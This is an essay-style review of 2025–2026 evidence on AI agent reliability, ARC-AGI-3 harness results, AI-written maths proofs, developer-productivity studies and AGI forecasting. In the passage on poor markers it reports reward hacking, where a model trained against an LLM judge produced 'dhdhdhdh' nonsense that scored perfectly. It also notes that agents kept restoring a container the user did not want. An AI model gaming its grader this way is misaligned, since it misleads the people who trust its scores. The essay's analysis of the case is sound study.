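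*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates several qualities that a single success rate combines. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, which GPT-5 failed to do on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. It is robust if small changes do not make it fail, unlike the systems Hassabis described that fail at elementary maths when someone rewords the question. It is predictable if people can tell in advance when it is likely to fail. Staying within authorised scope is a separate kind of reliability, because an agent can complete a task by doing something without permission.

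Predictability can matter more to an employer than accuracy. Suppose one sales assistant gets ten reports out of a hundred wrong but marks those ten as doubtful, while another gets only two wrong but doesn't mark them. The manager can check the first assistant's ten doubtful reports and send out the rest, but she has to read all hundred of the second assistant's reports to find the two mistakes.

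## Can models handle work unlike their training data?

A more reliable sales assistant would still be of limited use if it could only write the kinds of report it was trained on. In October 2025, agents kept misreading Karpathy's unusual nanochat code, but by December newer agents were doing most of his programming. The newer models may have gained general skill, which would carry over to jobs nobody trained them for. Or developers may have trained them on more kinds of code, in which case the next unfamiliar job will need its own training. If the second explanation is right, forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how much of the world's work companies can turn into training tasks.

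The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, takes the second view in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that reasoning models can automate any field if they learned enough about it in pretraining and get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. The foundation finds the need for prior knowledge strange, because it thinks people can reason about things they know little about. Mowshowitz, who considers knowledge part of thinking, would probably find it less strange.

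### One mark for the whole attempt

Karpathy's criticism of reinforcement learning helps explain why exact marking matters so much. Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It makes 100 attempts, and three of them end with the right answer, 5,050:

- One attempt pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and gets 50 pairs that each add up to 101.
- Another starts adding the numbers one by one, loses its place, gives up, and only then finds the pairs.
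- Another multiplies an average of 50 by 101 numbers. The average is really 50.5 and there are only 100 numbers, but the two mistakes cancel out.

A teacher would treat these three attempts very differently, but the training procedure only compares the final answer with the answer key. It therefore makes every token in all three more likely, including the wasted additions and both mistakes. If one of the other 97 attempts found the pairs but got the last multiplication wrong, it gets no credit for finding them.

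Karpathy told Patel that this was like "sucking supervision through a straw". A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and when only 3% of attempts succeed it carries about 0.19 bits on average. The 100 marks provide about 19 bits. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, those 19 bits are spread over 100,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining every token comes with its own right answer. Karpathy said that a person would never learn by this procedure, because someone who has solved a problem reviews the solution and works out which parts went well.

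He called reinforcement learning terrible but thought earlier methods were much worse. Unlike imitation learning, which needs an expert's solution to copy, reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade the answer, and it can find solutions no person would have thought of.

Training on many problems also tends to correct the bad lessons. Two mistakes that cancel in one sum will rarely cancel in the next, but looking for pairs will keep working, so training gradually favours the better method. Getting so little feedback from each attempt makes learning slow but doesn't prevent it. The slowness matters little when a computer can mark millions of attempts, but it matters a great deal when each attempt takes a week and a person has to read the result.

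### Why models make poor markers

An obvious improvement would be to grade every step instead of only the answer. Karpathy said this was hard to automate because a program can easily check whether an answer equals 5,050 but can't easily score a partial solution. Many companies were trying to use another LLM to grade the steps.

In one such case he described, a model was learning to solve maths problems, with an LLM marking its solutions, and its marks suddenly jumped to perfect. When the researchers read the solutions, they found that each began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The LLM had not encountered anything like this in training, and it gave the nonsense full marks.

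Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the mark, so the student model could find this weakness without understanding the judge. A judge with billions of weights will almost certainly overrate some strange text. Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training with a mark of zero, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought these would probably become harder to find with each round, though he wasn't sure. He estimated that developers could train against an LLM judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not 100 or 1,000.

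Small biases in an AI grader can be harder to spot than nonsense. If the grader slightly overrates business plans written in a confident tone, training will produce more confident plans, and people may take a long time to notice that the plans are no better. This is a problem for Brockman's hope that AI graders will extend reinforcement learning to work without a single right answer.

Karpathy worries that a model's reflections on a book are too alike to train on, which could also make models worse at unfamiliar work. If a chapter could prompt a hundred different thoughts but a model nearly always produces the same three, each round of training on its own reflections makes the other 97 rarer, and a new kind of job may need one of those. Karpathy thinks people also return to the same thoughts as they get older, while children still say things that shock adults.

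### Practice with an exact checker

Some of the most successful methods of 2025 and 2026 avoid these problems by using a checker that is much harder to fool. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such method for puzzles. A model invents new puzzles similar to known ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, almost any new puzzle of the same type will be close to one the model has practised.

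A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC Prize contest with a small model, with 4 billion weights, that trained on generated puzzles and again during the test. It solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on a different private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The foundation believes that the leading models have had dense practice of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that the number 3 meant green. ARC puzzles do use 3 for green, but the prompt mentioned neither the color code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model saw ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show that anyone generated millions more.

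In mathematics, the checker is usually Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so nonsense is rejected. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI announced ten Lean-checked results in August.

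An exact checker rejects nonsense, but it doesn't give the model more to learn from each attempt, since a failed proof still counts as failed however good its main idea was. It also doesn't help with work that has no exact answer. By October 2025, Karpathy had seen several papers on teaching models to review their own attempts, including one from Google, but none had convinced him that this would work in a leading model. He thought LLM training needed another three to five changes of that size.

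### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of which are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

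The foundation scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. But testers stop a model at about five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which must therefore have failed most levels outright, not just played them slowly.

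The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, although the ARC Prize Foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

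### What the harness gap measures

OpenAI had already investigated the effect of the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the foundation later found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra:

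| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

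But The Next Web's headline is exaggerated. Both columns of the table describe the same model with the same weights. OpenAI's setup saves and condenses what the model has already worked out but contains no strategies for the games. If the model couldn't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, a better record of its failures would not have raised its score to 99.9%.

Harnesses that do contain strategies behave differently. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had done part of the thinking for the model, and this harness helped only where their ideas fit the game.

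Most of the gap between Astra's two scores therefore seems to come from limited memory rather than an inability to handle novelty. A person who kept only brief notes and forgot everything else after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. That is reasonable, since office workers also need to choose what to record, but an employer can use whichever harness works better.

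With OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. In a separate test where Astra could write and run code, it built a small model of each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to deal with combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra could therefore predict the results of its actions, at least in a world simple enough to describe in code, whereas LeCun said in April that almost none of today's agents could.

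These results count against the claim that LLM-based systems can only handle what they have practised, but there are two reasons for caution. First, OpenAI could have generated similar games for training in the roughly five months between the release of the public games and Astra's results, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did. The private games differ from the public ones, so such practice would have had to teach something fairly general about exploring strange games. Second, the number of actions measures only what the model needed once it started playing, and Chollet would want to count any such practice too.

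The games are also much more clearly defined than most work. ARC Prize, which does not claim that Astra is AGI, notes that the rules never change and that each game has a definite goal. A player who finishes a level knows at once that the approach worked, whereas the biologist in Patel's story may not find out for weeks that she mistook a dot for a macrophage. A less important difference is cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers less than $18 a game, including the bonus for finishing.

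### Mathematics nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems remove one of these doubts, because no developer can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist yet. But someone has to check that the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had listed these ten as open because he didn't know of a solution.

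The following August, Bloom chose 68 problems he considered difficult and important, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

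The score of two out of 68 partly reflects the difficulty of the problems, since Bloom chose only those whose solution would earn a person a paper in a leading journal. Solutions must also be written in Lean, which makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove an advanced result that the original could cite.

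Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, bringing the total cost, including the first run, to over $220,000. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. It solved one of the five in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. The results therefore depended less on luck than on whether Astra could solve a given problem at all.

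That reach was growing quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. OpenAI has not put the model on sale, and its methods were less open than Epoch AI's, so the results are not directly comparable. But they show that AI could solve some of the problems weeks after Astra had failed on them in September.

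### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, which Karpathy said mathematicians might spend a while studying, contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI published it on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

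By late November OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company calls the collection raw research data and accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs may be wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and corrected another 14. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

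Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician for Information Age, reports that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. This is consistent with training that rewards correct answers. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it helps anyone understand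 the problem, so a model may become very good at writing valid proofs without getting better at explaining them.

The unreadable papers also make it harder to judge how original the work is. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, critics said it had ignored recent advances by people in its press release. Fournier-Facio, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, cited two earlier papers on one of the problems to show that people had not been stuck on it. Mathematicians normally build on other people's work, but this means that a long-open problem may be closer to known methods than people would expect from its age.

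The model may also have come up with some of the questions in the October release. Several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do what Hassabis considered much harder than solving problems, though someone would still have to decide whether the questions were worth asking.

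### Research without an answer key

AI research is a harder test than mathematics in one respect, because no program can decide whether a study has answered its question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished studies, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results.

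Two cases can't establish a general rule, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. But their verdict matches what METR's staff thought of the tests that models designed for them. Both groups criticized how the agents used the technical work, though the agents could do the work itself.

I know of no large study in which the same models do tasks that differ only in whether a program can check the answer. OpenAI's manuscripts could provide a partial comparison. If experts eventually find that nearly all of the proofs without a Lean version are correct, the model's mathematics is sound well beyond what Lean has checked. The comparison would be imperfect because the proofs without a Lean version may also be harder, and because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof far more than managers agree on what counts as a good report.

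For now, the evidence fits a view between the two explanations. Models can solve problems that are new to everyone, so they do more than repeat what they have practised. But their clearest successes come from games and proofs, where the rules are exact and success is unmistakable. Sceptics who expected novelty itself to stop LLM-based systems have had to revise their view quickly, since the best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The results so far are still consistent with the view that the limit is the lack of an exact check.

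Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with each new flagship model would help settle the matter. The questions would have to be new each time, and the judges should not know whether a person or an agent did the work. If models are gaining general skill, the judges should accept more of their research, even when developers have not trained the models on research of that kind. If models mainly learn what developers can grade, their benchmark scores will keep rising while the judges keep rejecting their research.

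## How well practitioners' impressions match measured work

Much of the evidence about AI agents comes from skilled people's accounts of their own work, such as Karpathy's two opposite reports from late 2025. But they do each task only once, with or without AI, so they have to guess how long it would have taken the other way. METR has tested how accurate these guesses are.

### The slowdown that developers did not notice

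For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. They allowed any AI tools on 136 of the 246 tasks and none on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

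The random choice matters because programmers normally give AI the tasks that suit it. If those tasks are also the easy ones, a simple comparison would make AI look faster than it is.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

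The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), so they could tell which tasks would be long. They misjudged only how AI would change those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter, though the study found no clear evidence that this explained the result.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Finally, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which is close to Patel's complaint about models and his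 podcast.

The trial covered only 16 people in an unusual setting, and its confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. They thought that AI might well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon do so even in this setting.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

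In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, but the 19% slowdown in the original trial is now a finding only about the tools of early 2025.

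METR thinks even the new estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks, and one avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one of these 20-hour tasks. With AI, her total falls from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If she gives the researchers only the nine short tasks, they will find no saving.

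METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Time had become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a time saving of about 20%.

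METR thinks developers had probably sped up since early 2025, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for how much. It bases this belief partly on conversations with the developers, and its first trial had shown how misleading such conversations can be. The developers' actions are better evidence. They turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI, which shows that they valued it, although they may have done so as much for comfort as for speed.

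### Twice as many pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers far more people, but without random assignment. It followed 802 of the developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

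By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold rise at April 2026 levels of use. When they treated the effect as a single average step, estimates ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

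The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so the added pull requests were not just small or routine ones. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That share would rise if more bad code were getting through, so the fall is good evidence against a large increase in obviously broken code. It is weaker evidence of quality, because a count of reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

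People reviewed a smaller share of this code as the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools were reviewing 84% of pull requests.

### How much of it becomes finished software

A pull request is only a step toward usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, led to about 17 times as many lines of code and 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But developers worked on only 50% more projects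 and published only 30% more releases (numbered versions of a finished program).

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to "weak links", the stages that people still do and that AI has not made faster. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that number implies. If *c* is the amount of code and *e* the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, then

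output = 1 / ∛(½/*c*³ + ½/*e*³)

When *c* and *e* are both 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. On these assumptions, a company that already has plenty of code gains almost nothing from writing more until the human stages speed up.

The 0.25 figure describes past data and could change if AI takes over more of the later stages. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since each release may now contain more. But data on users are consistent with the figure. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, while the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

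In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a different study, by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, of more than 700 software firms. After firms introduced agents, code output rose 30%, but the rate at which teams completed tasks and features did not change significantly, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Those data ended in March, and Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data to August. The revised paper shows 44% more code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues (the tasks and bug reports that a team tracks), according to Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The last figure is statistically borderline, and other economists have yet to review the paper. Still, the October headlines that agents produced more code but no more software may be out of date.

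### Flawed code, busy reviewers or slow companies

Finished work could lag behind code because agents write flawed code, because people cannot review it fast enough, or because companies have not reorganised around it. These studies contain some evidence for each explanation.

Reviewers should send flawed code back more often. In the October version of Chen and Stratton's paper, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents. The software company LinearB found that even the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. But He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written went through no more rounds of revision than others, though staff may have given AI the safer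 changes.

If reviewers are in short supply, pull requests should wait longer for review, and in Chen and Stratton's revised paper they wait 59.9% longer before a reviewer picks them up. Any large increase in volume would have this effect, even if the code were flawless. The review itself also takes 58.5% longer, possibly because the code is worse or because there is more of it to read. Hiring is a slow remedy, since people who already know the code do 82.8% of the reviews. AI reviewers have not solved the problem either, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), although teams with the heaviest load may be the most likely to try them.

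The way a company uses agents seems to matter a lot. In LinearB's data, weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents' pull requests, less than half the rate of the best, although they could presumably buy the same models. Their code may also be harder to work on, which could explain the gap. LinearB has a reason to stress organisational problems, because it sells a product meant to fix them.

The three explanations also overlap. The company that He and colleagues studied accepted far more code without human comment, and reversals did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary, in which case reviewers were never a hard limit, or perhaps the harm has yet to appear. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research, cites data from the analytics firm Faros on 22,000 developers in which bugs and incidents grew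 several times faster than individual output.

A large company could separate the explanations by giving randomly chosen teams one change each: a better model, more hours from reviewers who know their code, or a new process, such as automatic approval of low-risk changes. The change that most increased the number of finished features would show which limit was tightest. Reviewers would have to judge code without knowing who wrote it, and the company would have to count failures long enough to catch hidden defects.

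### Testing Patel's explanation for slow adoption

Patel argued in June 2025 that companies made little use of AI because models lacked the necessary abilities, not because managers were too cautious. Software firms are a good test of the claim about managers, since many have strongly encouraged AI use. By March 2026, 95% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that between 16% and 23% of 129,134 open-source GitHub projects had used agents in 2025, and described this as very high for tools only a few months old.

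So adoption in programming has mostly not been slow. The leader of the company that He and colleagues studied demanded a doubling and paid for unlimited use, yet the company still took ten months to approach the target. In the older parts of its code, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Patel was right that caution was not the main obstacle, at least in firms like these.

The evidence for the rest of his claim is weaker. Companies also review code written by people, so agents as good as a human colleague would still create a review backlog if they wrote three times as much code. METR's first trial supports Patel, because its developers complained that AI did not know the unwritten facts about their projects. But by late 2025, the ten developers who returned were probably working faster with AI, even though the agents they used still could not learn on the job.

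We also can't infer much about banks or hospitals from software, because their managers may be much more cautious. A better test there would compare offices that do the same work with the same model, some with managers who are eager to use it and some with managers who are reluctant. If Patel is right, the offices with eager managers will finish only slightly more work than the others, and both groups will use AI much more when a model that learns better arrives.

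### Why experienced people disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because practitioners work on different tasks. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so two engineers there could give opposite reports and both be right. Osmani (2026) says in *Agentic Code Review* that he has never been more optimistic about coding agents, but he also thinks a programmer working alone with no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

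Opinions also depend on the tools people had when they formed them. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%, and adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%. A programmer who last tried AI when it offered only autocomplete has seen less than a third of that increase.

The evidence on skill is mixed. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* describes a study of data up to the end of 2024 in which less experienced programmers used AI more, but experienced ones made almost all the productivity gains. He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. They also found that the effect grew from 12% when a developer first used AI to roughly a doubling after nine months. METR's first trial found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so developers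 may need months of practice before they benefit much.

This makes it hard to know what to credit when someone says a new model changed everything. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three releases of Claude, then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025. They found a jump just as large after the invented release. Karpathy says the models had really improved before he changed his mind in December 2025, but by then he had also spent more time working with agents.

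People with a stake in the answer may also give more weight to results that suit them. When METR published its first trial, Marcus (2025) wrote in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* that the slowdown it found would be "a serious blow" to generative AI's main use if it proved general. He quoted METR's caveats in the same post, but the result fitted what he had long argued. A doubling of pull requests similarly suits AI companies that hope to sell coding tools.

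Whatever their stake, people are more reliable about what they saw than about what would have happened otherwise. Karpathy could see in his own files that agents kept restoring a container he did not want. But to judge them "net unhelpful", he had to compare nanochat with a version written without them, which he never produced. Similarly, his later report that agents wrote about 80% of his code is much easier to check than any claim about how much faster they made him.

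Claims about speed matter most for forecasts of self-improving AI. If the engineers on whom Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate overrate their gains as METR's 16 programmers did, the estimate of 0.6 is too high, and self-sustaining acceleration is further off than that figure implies.

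## How a list of deficits becomes a forecast

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that it would take a decade to supply what agents were missing. Later that month, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, considered much the same gaps and reached a much earlier date. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) responded to Karpathy's claim in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, arguing that most of what remained was "business-as-usual research and engineering". Khoja gave a 50% chance that an AI system would score at least 95% on his team's test of general intelligence by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to a note on the essay, he later said that newer models had made him more confident.

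So people can start from similar lists and end up years apart. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* sets out the usual reasoning in its simplest form. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them, and concludes that AGI is as far away as the time it takes to solve each one. An argument like this has three premises:

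1. The missing ability is necessary for AGI.
2. Current methods will not supply it soon.
3. A fix will take about a certain number of years.

If the first premise is false, AGI can arrive while the gap remains. If the second is false, ordinary progress will close the gap. Only the third premise gives a date, and it usually has the least evidence.

### Is the missing ability necessary?

Whether AGI needs lasting memory depends partly on how AGI is defined. In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester declared that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* acknowledged that whatever GPT-6 Astra learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games "dies with the run", but under the firm's definition, the first stage of AGI only has to learn within a session. Under the definition that Khoja helped to write, a system with no lasting memory cannot be AGI, so the forgetful sales assistant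 could meet Forrester's definition but not this one.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several kinds of AGI definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human intelligence tests and how efficiently a system learns. It could not be judged under economic definitions, which would need data on AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones scored the claim alone and used evidence that is now old, so the individual verdicts matter less than how much they differed.

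Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed way to check a list of deficits. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. To test whether a model stores long-term memories, for example, someone might ask it to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. They gave these scores:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
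| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, but the scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed did not rise. If those three stayed where they were and the other seven became perfect, the total would be 77. At that overall pace, a model would reach 95 in about September 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. A score of 95 requires at least half marks for storing memories, because perfect scores in the other nine abilities add up to only 90, so Khoja's forecast depends on progress in that ability.

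### How the average decides the verdict

The total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. A harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is stricter still. Suppose a system has a perfect 100 in nine abilities and only its memory score varies:

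| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

In the first row, the same system is either 90% or 0% of the way to AGI. No experiment can decide which figure is right, because the choice depends on whether one thinks the other nine abilities can make up for having no memory.

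*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied several averages to the real scores. GPT-4 had an arithmetic mean of 27% and a geometric mean of 0%. GPT-5's overall score, the arithmetic mean, was 58% in this paper, and its geometric mean was 16%. Both models had a harmonic mean of 0%.

GPT-5's score of 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times smaller would have given GPT-5 a score of 8. The measure is also very sensitive to the first improvement above zero, since a memory score of 1 out of 100 would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39.

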